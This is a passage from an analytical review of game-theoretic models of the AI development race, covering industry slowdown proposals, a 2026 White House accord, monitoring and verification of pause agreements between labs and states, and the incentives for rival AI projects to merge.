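Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, backed the proposal and said that his company would also admit evaluators. Elon Musk endorsed it too, but thought that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. That would resemble the waiting that Stafford and colleagues model, where states delay deployment but keep learning at full speed. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support.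 President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins".

China's likely response is a weakness in the plan. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion article in The New Indian Express, points out that Amodei wants the United States to slow down while widening its lead over China through export controls on chips. The article compares this with a scenario in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* in which the leader pauses and the laggard races to catch up. In that model, the laggard stops racing when its fear of a disaster grows, and the article argues that restricting its chips would not have this effect.

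In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (November 2026) proposed laws that would include a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He still considered a complete pause infeasible and undesirable because he believed that developers could build AI safely, but added that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This is an if-then commitment whose trigger is Anthropic's own opinion, which rivals cannot observe. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job, but doesn't argue for it.

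Amodei also gives a reason a unilateral promise might influence rivals without any threat. When recruits join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies soon become more interested in it. In the two-by-two race, this would add a bonus to the payoff from restraint. Racing earns 1 more than restraint whatever the rival does, so any bonus above 1 would make restraint the better choice. OpenAI's decision to admit evaluators fits this account, but it gives up much less than slowing down would, so a bonus large enough to make a company admit evaluators might be too small to make it slow down.

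### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, along with OpenAI's president, signed the accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

The one-page document asks each company for four layers of control:

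- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats;
- an internal team that checks that the controls work and makes sure that the company fixes any problems;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and oversees the controls.

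The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The text states that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". The accord sets no limit on speed. Trump called it "morally binding", but it contains no penalties or means of enforcement, and it does not specify who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply, as NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026) points out.

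Gan argues that the accord will not slow the race, for this last reason. In his model, a lab weighs the gains from finishing a month sooner (an earlier payoff and a better chance of winning the commercial prize) against the extra danger to itself. It ignores the danger to the other labs. A racing lab therefore accepts another month of delay only if this lowers the cumulative hazard, the total of the monthly hazard rates, by at least 0.083. Under a common rule for all three labs, a reduction of 0.0025 would be enough. Most of the difference comes from the contest for the prize, and the accord changes neither the prize nor the advantage of finishing early.

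The accord could still reduce the danger by making labs do more safety research. If every lab raised its safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. It would fall further if the labs did not respond by putting all their remaining computing power into capability research, raising its share from 50% to 75%. A common rule on speed would reduce the chance to 5.8% with safety research at 5%, and to 4.1% with it at 25%.

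A fall of 21 percentage points is larger than the 18-point fall Gan finds when one lab acts alone and almost stops its capability research. That would be a considerable achievement for a voluntary accord, but the text does not require that much safety research, or any particular amount.

Gan's numbers depend on the assumed 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed. If he lowers it to 25%, a racing lab still demands about seven times as large a reduction in hazard as a common rule would. The claim that the accord won't slow the race depends more on the model's structure. Each lab chooses one constant level of capability research, so it cannot speed up or slow down in response to what it learns about a rival. Customers' payments do not affect that choice, and the accord does not restrict it. Gan accepts that letting strategies change over time could alter the result, and that his model does not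 measure how well monitoring and oversight work.

In his September essay, published before Gan's paper, Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step in making any promise about pace verifiable. He later wrote that the accord advocated similar steps across the industry. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, pacing is harder to sustain if each firm sees the other's progress only after a delay. Audits could therefore slow a race indirectly by showing each firm what the others are doing. But as Gan notes, the accord does not require companies to publish audit results, so a rival may learn nothing from them.

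### Which promises would count as strategies

A modeller could treat a promise as a binding strategy only if the company cannot withdraw it when keeping it becomes burdensome. Anthropic wrote its own pause commitment, judged whether it applied and removed it in February 2026, so a model should represent it as an announced intention that Anthropic could revise at any time. The same is true of the current frameworks, because each company can change its own rules.

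OpenAI's rival clause comes closest in form to a conditional commitment because it names a rival's action and a response. But OpenAI only reserves the right to respond, and even when rivals behave well, its leadership decides whether to restrain the company. A cautious rival would therefore assume that the gap between a and b is small.

The commitment to embedded evaluators is different because Anthropic has begun to carry it out. A model should represent it as a change in what other people can learn about the company. It does not commit Anthropic to any particular speed.

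Legislation could make some of these promises binding. GovAI observes that regulation in California, New York and the European Union already builds on company frameworks. A law that held companies to their own frameworks would still let them write weaker ones. Gan points out that turning the accord's four layers into law would still let each lab set its own speed. Amodei's proposed speed limit would bind every company it covered, so none of them would need to trust the others' promises.

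Even a non-binding announcement can affect a race in which restraint is worthwhile if others show it too. If the companies were playing RAND's coordination game, public support from the heads of four rivals might raise their confidence in each other's restraint above the two-thirds needed to make restraint worthwhile. In a prisoner's dilemma, that support would make no difference, even if every company believed it.

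## Monitoring and verified agreements

A developer that has promised to slow down may secretly speed up. A verified agreement guards against this by including enough monitoring to show whether the parties comply. Monitoring is any activity that gives one player evidence of what another is doing, such as taking satellite photographs or inspecting a data centre.

Detection discourages cheating only if it leaves the other side time to respond. Suppose A and B agree to restrain themselves in the two-by-two race, but B races in secret. If A finds out before B's lead becomes decisive, A races too, and each gets 1. If A finds out later or never, B gets 4. If the probability of timely detection is q, B expects 4 − 3q from cheating and 3 from keeping the agreement, so it keeps the agreement if q is at least one third. An inspection that is certain to expose B, but too late for A to respond, leaves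 q at zero. A's response window is the time it has to discover and answer a secret advance.

### Models that rivals cannot see

AI companies often have stronger models than the ones they have released. Fudenberg and Koh add this to the model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* by having each firm deploy its progress after a fixed delay, L. Rivals can't see the progress until then, and only deployed models produce profits and danger. A firm that has been holding its speed down to g can switch to full speed, 1, and its rival won't see the change until L later. By then the firm has a lead of (1 − g)L, which it keeps even if the rival also races at full speed from then on.

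Whether pacing survives depends on how the effective hazard compares with the two cutoffs from their main model.

- Below the lower cutoff, (1 − g)(α − β), no lag is short enough. Racing is worth more than pacing even if the rival sees it at once.
- Between the cutoffs, pacing is an equilibrium only if the lag is no longer than a limit, L*, provided that the hazard can never reach the upper cutoff.
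- From the upper cutoff, (1 − g)α, upwards, pacing is an equilibrium at any lag, because each firm prefers to pace whatever it learns about the other.

With a constant hazard λ, the limit is easy to calculate. Let a = r − α + βg + λ and b = r − α + β + λ. Secret racing is then worth

(1 − e⁻ᵃᴸ)/a + e⁻ᵃᴸ/b.

At a lag of zero, this equals 1/b, the value of joint racing. As the lag grows, it approaches 1/a, the value of racing against a rival that never reacts. In the example from the section on pausing, with a hazard of 0.9, joint racing is worth 0.345, pacing 0.4, and racing that is never noticed 0.417. Secret racing is worth more than pacing once the lag exceeds about 0.61 units of time, which is 18 years if firms discount future profits at 10% a year.

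That limit is very generous, but it shrinks quickly as the hazard falls below the example's 3% a year. At 2% a year the longest lag is 2.6 years, and at 1.73%, just above the lower cutoff, it is about six months. The race in the example is also slow, with full speed adding less than 7% a year to a firm's profits. If growth, hazard and discounting were all ten times as fast, each of these lags would be a tenth as long. Hidden models therefore do the most damage to pacing when the danger barely justifies it or when the race is fast.

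Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the lag by letting an embedded evaluator such as METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, report on their internal progress. A shorter lag would widen the range of hazards at which pacing is possible, but it would not guarantee pacing, because joint racing is a Nash equilibrium at every lag.

Delays in learning that a rival has stopped can also prolong the race in Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, where a firm that stops can never restart. If firms learn of a stop instantly, no equilibrium takes the technology past a certain ceiling. If they learn of it after a random delay that is long enough on average, endless racing becomes an equilibrium, because a firm that stops first spends too long exposed to a rival that is still advancing. In one example with a discount rate of 10% a year, this happens when the average delay exceeds 15 years.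 When delays are short, the firms may still pass the ceiling, but the expected overshoot shrinks roughly in proportion to the delay. Monitoring in this model lets a firm show its rival that it has stopped, rather than catching cheats.

### Gan's agreement game

Monitoring also has to be worthwhile for both sides. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) studies two countries that could agree to pause capability research while continuing safety research. Each cell lists the leading country's payoff first, and the payoffs exclude the cost of monitoring.

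| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader pauses** | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| **Leader advances** | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

These payoffs assume that each country values survival at 1 and full control of the technology at 4, and that the two share control equally if they both pause or both advance. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Advancing lowers a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2. Each country therefore gets 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5 if both pause, while a country that advances as its rival pauses gets 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2. Without monitoring, the game is a prisoner's dilemma.

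The countries play in four steps.

1. The leader proposes a level of monitoring, m, which is the average number of times a month that monitors would discover a secret programme. If the follower refuses, both race.
2. If the follower accepts, each country pays 27m.
3. Each country pauses or secretly advances.
4. If only one advances, the other finds out within its response window, w, with probability 1 − e⁻ᵐʷ. It can then restart its own programme or keep waiting.

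A country that discovers cheating gets 1.0 by restarting and 0.6 by waiting, so its threat to restart is credible. A country that cheats therefore gets 1.0 if it is caught in time and 3.2 otherwise. Cheating brings no gain if its expected payoff, 1.0 + 2.2e⁻ᵐʷ, is at most 2.5, which requires mw to be at least ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383. Gan uses this number to measure how tempting a secret advance is.

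The countries must also prefer the agreement to a race. Mutual restraint is worth 1.5 more to each country than mutual racing, so neither will accept monitoring that lowers its payoff by more than 1.5, and m can be at most 1.5/27, or 0.0556 a month. Deterrence requires m to be at least 0.383 divided by the response window in months, so m can meet both conditions only if the window is at least 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months.

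At the start of the pause the window is 12 months, so m needs to be only 0.0319. Monitors would then take 31 months on average to discover a secret programme, and would have only a 32% chance of discovering it within the window. This is enough because a cheat would lose more than twice as much if caught (1.5) as it would gain if not (0.7).

The minimum level of monitoring deters cheating, but a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Reducing its chance of success to 10% would take six times as much monitoring and cost each country 5.2, more than the 1.5 it gains from the agreement. The agreement would therefore give little protection against a government that misjudged its own interests.

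Mutual racing also remains an equilibrium after the countries sign the agreement. A country that expects the other to advance secretly gets 1.0 by doing the same. Pausing gets it 1.0 if it discovers the advance in time and 0.6 if it doesn't. Gan proves that the countries can cooperate under these conditions, but not that they will.

### Why the window shrinks

In Gan's example, a follower that is six months behind needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped. Ideas spreading from the leader provide 81% of the follower's progress at first, but this contribution shrinks as the two get closer, so the follower closes the last part of the gap mainly through its own slower research.

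Both countries' computing power keeps doubling every six months during the pause. A secret programme that begins later has more chips, so it takes less time to catch up, even though the visible gap between the countries has not changed.

| Months into the pause | Time the follower needs to catch up (months) | Payoff from the agreement after monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.49 |
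| 12 | 8.6 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.70 |

The window reaches its critical length of 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, the countries could still deter cheating, but monitoring would leave each with less than the 1.0 it gets from racing, so they would reject it. A detection standard that was good enough at first can also become useless. If the follower cheats at month 12 and monitors take ten months to notice, the follower will have overtaken the leader by then.

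Gan varies the terms to find out how much longer or shorter the agreement could last.

| Change to the example | Last month of cooperation |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never begins |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the leader's level of safety research | 25.5 |
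| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never begins |

Halving the cost cuts the critical window to 3.45 months. Cooperation then lasts until month 31.8, when too little of the planned 36-month pause remains for a cheat to catch up. An agreement could also begin with a follower that matched the leader's computing power, since that follower would need 4.4 months to catch up. Doubling the cost raises the critical window to 13.8 months, which is more than the follower needs to catch up even at the start.

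The safety term requires the follower to do as much safety research as the leader while both comply. In Gan's simulation, this cuts the chance of catastrophe during and after a 36-month pause by about a third, from 2.3% to 1.6%. Applying the same proportional cut to the game's 10% risk raises the payoff from cooperation to 2.6. Cheating becomes less tempting and each country is willing to give up more for monitoring, so a window of 5.44 months is enough.

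The dates are only illustrations. Gan states that no evidence guides the values for survival and control, and he also chose the catastrophe risks and monitoring costs. When he replaces the game's risks with the much higher ones from his simulation, where a race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe, the agreement cannot begin until month 6.1 and fails after month 10.4. At first, a race is so dangerous that a country would rather let a cheat win than resume racing, so its threat to resume is not credible. Safety research during the pause makes a race survivable enough to make the threat credible.

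The game also treats being overtaken as a decisive loss. In Gan's own simulation, a leader that the follower overtakes during the pause still finishes first after restarting, so being overtaken would be decisive only if a temporary lead were valuable in itself, perhaps as a military advantage. The leader's secret programme would also speed up as its computing power grew. If it needed 12 months of full-speed progress to gain a decisive lead, cooperation would end at month 12.4.

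The model leaves out an agreement that also freezes the number of chips on each side, which could matter more than any of these adjustments. It assumes that computing power grows at a fixed rate whatever the countries agree. Under a freeze, the follower's catch-up time would stop falling, and the 18.9-month limit would disappear. The AI Futures Project's Plan A, which Gan uses as his test case, has the United States and China pause for five years and lets each country's inspectors count the other's chips. A freeze would give those inspectors more to check, but without one, a five-year pause would need much cheaper monitoring or a much larger gain from cooperation than in Gan's example.

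### When information makes a race safer

These results seem to contradict the racing-to-the-precipice model, in which knowing something about capabilities, rather than nothing, never reduces the danger teams face. The results differ because teams in the older model choose only once, so they cannot react to what they learn. Fudenberg and Koh point out that questions about observing and coordinating with a rival do not arise in that model.

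A small change to the older model shows how much this matters. In the earlier example of two teams with no knowledge of capabilities, each team's expected payoff is 0.5 if both take full care, 0.25 in equilibrium, and 0.54 if it breaks a promise to take full care while its rival keeps the same promise. Suppose the rival discovers the cheating with probability q, in time to revise its own choice, and both then fall back to the equilibrium. The expected payoff from cheating is 0.25q + 0.54(1 − q). This is less than 0.5 once q is above about 15%, so both teams can keep to full care, and the risk of disaster falls from one half to zero.

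Monitoring can show a team that its rival has kept a promise, which gives the team a reason to keep its own. But it may also reveal that the rival is strong, which gives the team a reason to take more risks. An evaluator who reports only whether a company is within an agreed limit would provide most of the benefit while revealing less about how close the race is.

More information can do harm even when players can react to it. Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* also considers firms that fear their rival will keep going whatever happens. In one example, each firm believes there is only about an 8% chance that its rival is willing to stop, and discounts the future at 10% a year.

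- If news of a stop takes more than 2.3 years on average, there is an equilibrium in which willing firms stop immediately, though endless racing is an equilibrium too.
- If it takes between about seven months and 2.3 years, every equilibrium is an endless race. Each firm would rather keep going until it has seen its rival stop, so two willing firms wait for each other for ever.
- If it takes less than about seven months, stopping first becomes worthwhile, because a willing rival will soon follow. Endless racing between two willing firms is then no longer certain.

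A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore eliminate the only safe equilibrium when trust is in this range. When trust is higher, faster news is much less likely to cause harm.

### What inspectors could check

The models treat monitoring as a number, such as a delay or a rate of discovery. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that draws on 18 expert interviews, examines how states could do it in practice. It covers activities that use thousands of advanced chips over several months. Inspectors would have to check that each country has described its declared activities accurately and that it has no undeclared ones, in either known or hidden data centres.

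Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to verify compliance with an AI agreement. Security features built into AI chips could record what the chips do. Devices attached to the network could intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors could measure physical signs of activity such as power use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence agencies. Each could in principle verify compliance alone, so a country trying to cheat might have to defeat all six.

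*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) organises a similar survey around what the parties to a treaty might need to know. The table combines the two surveys.

| What to verify | Methods | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Location of chips | Inspectors count chips and install cameras, or chips report their own location | Smuggling, and the theft of the secret key that proves a chip's identity |
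| Hidden data centres | Tracking the chip supply, whistleblowers, intelligence | Nobody knows how reliably these would expose a determined state |
| Size of training runs | Owners keep records of chip use, and inspectors repeat samples of the work and compare the total with power use | Both sides need a computing centre they trust, and a country could spread training over many small sites |
| Results of model tests | Secure hardware runs the tests without showing either side the other's secrets | Existing chips may not withstand attacks by a state, and the tests themselves are immature |
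| Use of finished models | Strong security keeps a model inside a data centre that inspectors watch | Inspectors have to know about every copy |

Counting chips is the most practical place to start. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical inspections could begin immediately if governments allowed them, and that tracking chips is more reliable than searching for secret data centres because few companies can make the chips. But inspectors who know where the chips are still don't know what they are being used for. One promising remedy is to limit the connections between groups of chips. For example, a group of 128 chips could have fast links within the group and very slow links to anything outside it, so the chips could answer users' questions but not join a large training run. Inspectors could check the wiring without seeing any code.

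Most of the other technical methods need years of work. Scher and Thiergart estimate that engineers could design and test one version of a tamper-proof monitoring processor in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the chip features, network devices and sensors until researchers have solved a long list of problems, including how to recognise code written to fool inspectors.

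Whistleblower programmes and interviews need little new technology, but their effectiveness depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. In Gan's example, monitoring at the start needs only a 32% chance of catching a secret programme within a year. By month 18, it would need the same chance within about seven months. Whistleblowers and interviews might meet the initial requirement without any new devices, since a large AI project needs many staff, but nobody has measured how often they would catch a secret programme.

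Gan also assumes that every discovery is true and public. Real evidence will often be ambiguous. A jump in a data centre's power use might come from a secret training run or from more customers. A country that responded to a false alarm would restart the race by mistake. Monitors could avoid this by waiting for stronger evidence, but they would then have less time to respond.

### Whether rivals want to cheat

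How reliable monitoring needs to be depends on what a country would gain by racing alone. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that it would gain very little. They address people who want the United States to race China to artificial superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. The case for racing assumes that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this.

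Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions and argue that these make racing extremely dangerous. A rival that expected to be at another country's mercy might go to war to prevent it. A system that could overpower any army would be catastrophic if its developers lost control of it. The sudden leap in ability that a decisive advantage requires would also make the system harder to control. Even if the developers kept control, the few people in charge would have enough power to end democracy in their own country.

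Katzke and Futerman conclude that the countries are in a trust dilemma, another name for a stag hunt, rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In their illustration, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A country therefore does best by holding back if its rival does. If it thinks its rival will hold back with probability p, it expects 10p from holding back and 1 + p from racing, so it should hold back if p is above one ninth, compared with two-thirds in RAND's coordination game. They therefore think verification could be far from perfect, since it mainly needs to give each side some initial trust.

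Gan's game is a prisoner's dilemma because a country that advances alone faces only a 20% chance of catastrophe. If that chance were above 34%, with everything else the same, a lone advance would be worth less than mutual restraint, and the game would become a trust dilemma. Countries would then need monitoring only to reassure each other. Which game applies therefore depends on how dangerous governments think winning would be. Katzke and Futerman don't estimate the chance of losing control, so their argument will not persuade a government confident that it can keep control.

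Secrecy also weakens the argument. A rival would go to war over the project only if it discovered it, so a government that expected to keep its project hidden would worry less about war. Katzke and Futerman answer that other countries would easily notice the enormous data centres involved. They acknowledge that this could change if developers learned to spread training across many sites or to train with far less computing power.

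The argument also relies on each government believing that the other is rational. Katzke and Futerman suggest that this belief could be nearly enough to sustain an agreement. In *Racing to Ruin*, doubts about the other side's rationality make every equilibrium an endless race when trust is low.

### When transparency is itself a threat

Countries have often refused inspections even when they had nothing to hide. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) explains this with a model in which one state may secretly build weapons and another may monitor it, respond with weapons of its own or go to war. The first state can open itself to monitoring, which makes cheating easier to detect. But inspectors may also learn where its forces are weak, which improves the other state's prospects in a conflict. An agreement has to reveal enough to prove compliance without revealing so much that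 the monitoring state is tempted to exploit what it learns, and sometimes no level of openness meets both conditions.

Coe and Vaynman find this problem in three periods that account for almost 40% of the world's military build-up over the past two centuries. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections because it believed the United States would use what they revealed to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The obstruction sustained the suspicion that Iraq still had weapons programmes, which contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, France insisted on inspections to make sure Germany stayed weak, and Britain resisted them because they would have exposed its own weaknesses. The most successful agreement of that period limited only large warships, which spies could count without inspections. During the Cold War, the superpowers mostly limited weapons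 that each could monitor from outside, and they accepted only inspections that would reveal little else.

AI could make the problem worse, because inspectors may need to examine the things a rival most wants to steal. An inspector who can read a model's code and parameters to check how a company trained it may be able to copy them, and an attacker could use a list of data centres to choose targets. Baker and colleagues therefore consider only methods that could keep models, data and code confidential, which is one reason so many of the methods need further research.

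Katzke and Futerman expect the problem to be milder for superintelligence than for AI in general. They draw on Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who argue that arms control is easiest when a technology's military uses look different from its civilian ones and when the technology is not yet embedded in the economy or the armed forces. A superintelligence project might meet both conditions, especially if a country kept its training centres separate from its army's computers. But in Gan's model, as in real AI companies, research and customer services can use the same chips, so governments would have to create the separation before they could rely on it.

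The monitoring cost in Gan's game covers only resources, as he acknowledges. If each country also lost as much in security from inspections as it spent on them, the effect would be the same as doubling the price of monitoring, and the countries would never sign. The outcome of the game depends on the total of spending and lost security per discovery, so a method that reveals little besides compliance, such as checking the wiring between groups of chips, could be worth using even if the equipment were expensive.

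## Merging rival projects

Developers that merge have less need to monitor each other, because they no longer have separate projects to hide. Armstrong and colleagues recommended mergers, but the teams in their model could not choose to merge. When the model includes that choice, the teams often prefer to stay separate.

### Would two teams merge?

This calculation uses Armstrong and colleagues' formula for teams that know nothing about capabilities, but it does not appear in their paper. With μ = 1 and an enmity of 1, each of n teams chooses a safety level of 1/n and wins with probability 1/n. A team gets nothing if it loses or causes a disaster, so its expected payoff is 1/n².

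Suppose two teams can merge before the race starts. The merged team draws one capability, like any other team. The two partners split its payoff equally, with nothing deducted for merging. The race then has n − 1 teams, so each partner's expected payoff is 1/[2(n − 1)²].

| Number of teams | All separate | Each partner if two merge | Each outsider if two merge | Each team if all merge | A team that leaves the full merger |
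|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.250 | 0.500 | none | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| 3 | 0.111 | 0.125 | 0.250 | 0.333 | 0.250 |
| 4 | 0.063 | 0.056 | 0.111 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 5 | 0.040 | 0.031 | 0.063 | 0.200 | 0.250 |

In a race between three teams, if two merge, each partner's payoff rises from 1/9 to 1/8. With four teams, merging lowers each partner's payoff from 1/16 to 1/18, so no pair would merge, even though doing so would cut the risk of disaster from 75% to 67%.

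The merger leaves the partners worse off because they give up one of their two chances to win. In the race with four teams, their combined chance of winning falls from 1/2 to 1/3, while the chance that the winner's AI works rises from 1/4 to 1/3. Each outsider gets the same extra safety without giving anything up, and its own chance of winning also rises from 1/4 to 1/3.

With three teams, a merger benefits both partners, but the outsider gains ten times as much as each of them. Each team would therefore prefer the other two to merge, and all three might wait. With four teams, each partner loses by merging, and each outsider gains seven times as much as each partner loses. If the model allowed payments between teams, either outsider could compensate both partners and still come out ahead.

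The result depends heavily on the merged team drawing only one capability. The team might instead be able to use the better of two draws, for example if its members had been trying different methods. Solving the model again for four teams with this change gives each partner about 0.074, more than the 0.063 it gets alone, so both now benefit from merging. Each outsider still gets more than a partner, about 0.083. The risk falls slightly less than before, to 69%, because the outsiders take less care against a stronger opponent.

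### Would every team merge?

If all n teams merge, the merged team has no rivals, so it takes full care and earns 1. Each original team gets 1/n, which is more than the 1/n² it gets by racing, however many teams there are.

The full merger may still break up. If one team leaves and the others stay together, the race has two teams, and the team that left has an expected payoff of 1/4. With more than four teams in total, this is more than its share of the full merger. With five, for example, a team that leaves raises its own payoff from 0.20 to 0.25, but it cuts each remaining member's payoff to 0.063 and raises the risk of disaster from zero to 50%.

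The remaining four might stay together if they look far enough ahead. A second team that left would get 1/9 instead of 1/16 if nobody followed it. But the last three members would then have 1/27 each, less than the 1/25 they would get if everyone separated, so the merger would dissolve. A team that foresaw this would prefer to keep its 1/16. Five farsighted teams could therefore end up with four merged and one outside. The risk would be 50%, compared with 80% if they had never merged, but each team would want to be the one outside.

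A company can't simply withdraw from a completed merger, but its researchers can quit and start a rival, as Anthropic's founders did after leaving OpenAI.

### The merger paradox

Economists found the same result in ordinary markets. In *Losses from Merger* (1980), Salant, Switzer and Reynolds studied firms that sell an identical product and each choose how much to make, taking the others' output as given. The paper was published in a journal in 1983 as *Losses From Horizontal Merger*, and its main result is now known as the merger paradox.

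When two of these firms merge, they cut their combined output to raise the price. The other firms respond by producing more, which reduces the benefit to the partners and can leave them worse off. With identical firms, constant unit costs and a straight-line demand curve, a merger of two firms always lowers their combined profit if any other firm remains. Under the same assumptions, a merger short of a monopoly is profitable only if it includes at least 80% of the firms, while a merger of the whole industry is always profitable.

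In this example, each of N firms earns a profit proportional to 1/(N + 1)². A market with three firms therefore has the same payoffs, up to scale, as the race with four teams, and two of the firms lose by merging for the same numerical reason. But outsiders in the market respond to a merger by expanding, which harms the merged firm, while outsiders in the race become more careful, which helps the merged team. The merged team loses because it gives up a draw.

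The savings from a merger may not cover its losses. Salant and colleagues point out that if a merger loses $100 before any savings, closing one of the two plants must save more than $100 in fixed costs to make the merger worthwhile. AI developers might save far more, since one large training run could replace two, but the Salant model doesn't measure those savings.

Salant and colleagues also suggest a way to model merging as a choice. Executives first decide how to group the plants, knowing that the managers will then compete as the market model predicts. Mergers that would harm all their members never form. In a race model, company boards could first choose the mergers, and development teams could then choose how much safety to give up.

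### How resources change the effect

A merged AI company would probably have more computing power and staff than either of its predecessors. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues model this by dividing a fixed pool of resources among the firms, so that fewer firms means more resources for each. Each firm splits its resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays AGI. In the model, being first is extremely valuable, and a catastrophe harms every firm, whoever causes it.

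Adding firms makes the race faster and more dangerous. If the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

As a made-up example, suppose AGI is worth 10 to the firm that builds it and nothing to its rivals, a catastrophe is worth −100 to everyone, and the chance of catastrophe is 20% whoever builds it. Building AGI is then worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12 to a firm, while letting a rival build it is worth −0.2 × 100 = −20. Each firm would prefer that nobody built AGI, but would rather build it than let a rival do so.

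Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on safety depends on the same critical number of firms. Below that number, extra resources reduce the risk of catastrophe because firms can spend more on safety as well as speed. Above it, they increase the risk. A limit on computing power could therefore backfire in an industry with few firms. Dziuda, one of the model's authors, suggested in an interview with the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that governments could limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain.

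An extra competitor can also help if it is cautious enough. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a public project designed to put safety before speed could encourage private firms to slow down. The effect of adding or removing a developer therefore depends on how that developer would behave. Merging a careful laboratory into a reckless one would leave fewer competitors, but it might remove the one that was restraining the others.

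Gan reaches a similar conclusion about the number of labs with a different model. If adding labs leaves the industry's total hazard at a given research share unchanged, each lab bears a smaller part of the hazard it creates, so it races harder. If each new lab instead adds its own hazard, labs may do less capability research in response, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates.

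Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues treat consolidation as a policy. Even if merging firms would make a race safer, there may be no two firms that would merge voluntarily.

### OpenAI's promise to help a leading rival

A developer can also leave the race by helping a rival finish it. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI worried that late AGI development could become a race without time for precautions. It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It left the details to individual agreements but suggested that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

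This is a conditional commitment, and it could greatly reduce the risk of disaster in the racing-to-the-precipice model. In the earlier example, where two teams know each other's capabilities, enmity is 1 and the leader is ahead by 0.3, the leader's safety is 0.3 and the second team gets nothing. If the second team promised to stop competing with any leader that took full care, the leader could take full care without losing the race, and the risk of disaster would fall from 70% to zero. The second team would lose nothing by keeping its promise, and even a small share of the prize would make it better off.

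But the second team would be tempted to break the promise. Once the leader takes full care, the second team can win with a safety level just below 0.7, which gives it an expected payoff just below 0.7. The leader should therefore take full care only if something prevents the second team from breaking its promise.

OpenAI's promise had no such protection. OpenAI would have judged for itself whether a rival shared its values and was close enough to success. In a tight race, several projects, including OpenAI's own, could pass the two-year test at once, and the charter had no rule for which of them should give way. A rival could hardly have relied on the promise when deciding how careful to be, although it had some reason to look careful because the promise covered only "safety-conscious" projects.

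The promise may no longer apply. In April 2026, Altman set out a new list of principles for OpenAI in *Our principles* (2026). Desmarais (2026) reported in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing* that the list does not mention stepping aside. Instead, Altman expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. He also promises to resist power being concentrated in a few hands, which is a reason not to join forces with the leading project. OpenAI left the charter on its website, so outsiders can't be sure which document would guide it.

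### One national or international project

A government could merge the projects itself. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to race to AGI. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes one way to set up such a project. Under the Defense Production Act, the president can make companies accept contracts needed for national defence and can control the distribution of essential materials. The government might use the Act to take so much computing power that nobody else could train a leading model, without formally nationalising any company. Whether the law would allow this in practice is disputed.

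No merged project exists yet. President Trump named four officials in October 2026 to lead a Super Intelligence Force, but Stan reported that it has no statutory authority (*Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, 2026).

In a race model, a forced merger is a move by a new player, the government. Forcing the merger solves the problem of teams that prefer to wait for others to merge, because no team can stay outside. But the government has its own aims, which may include beating another country.

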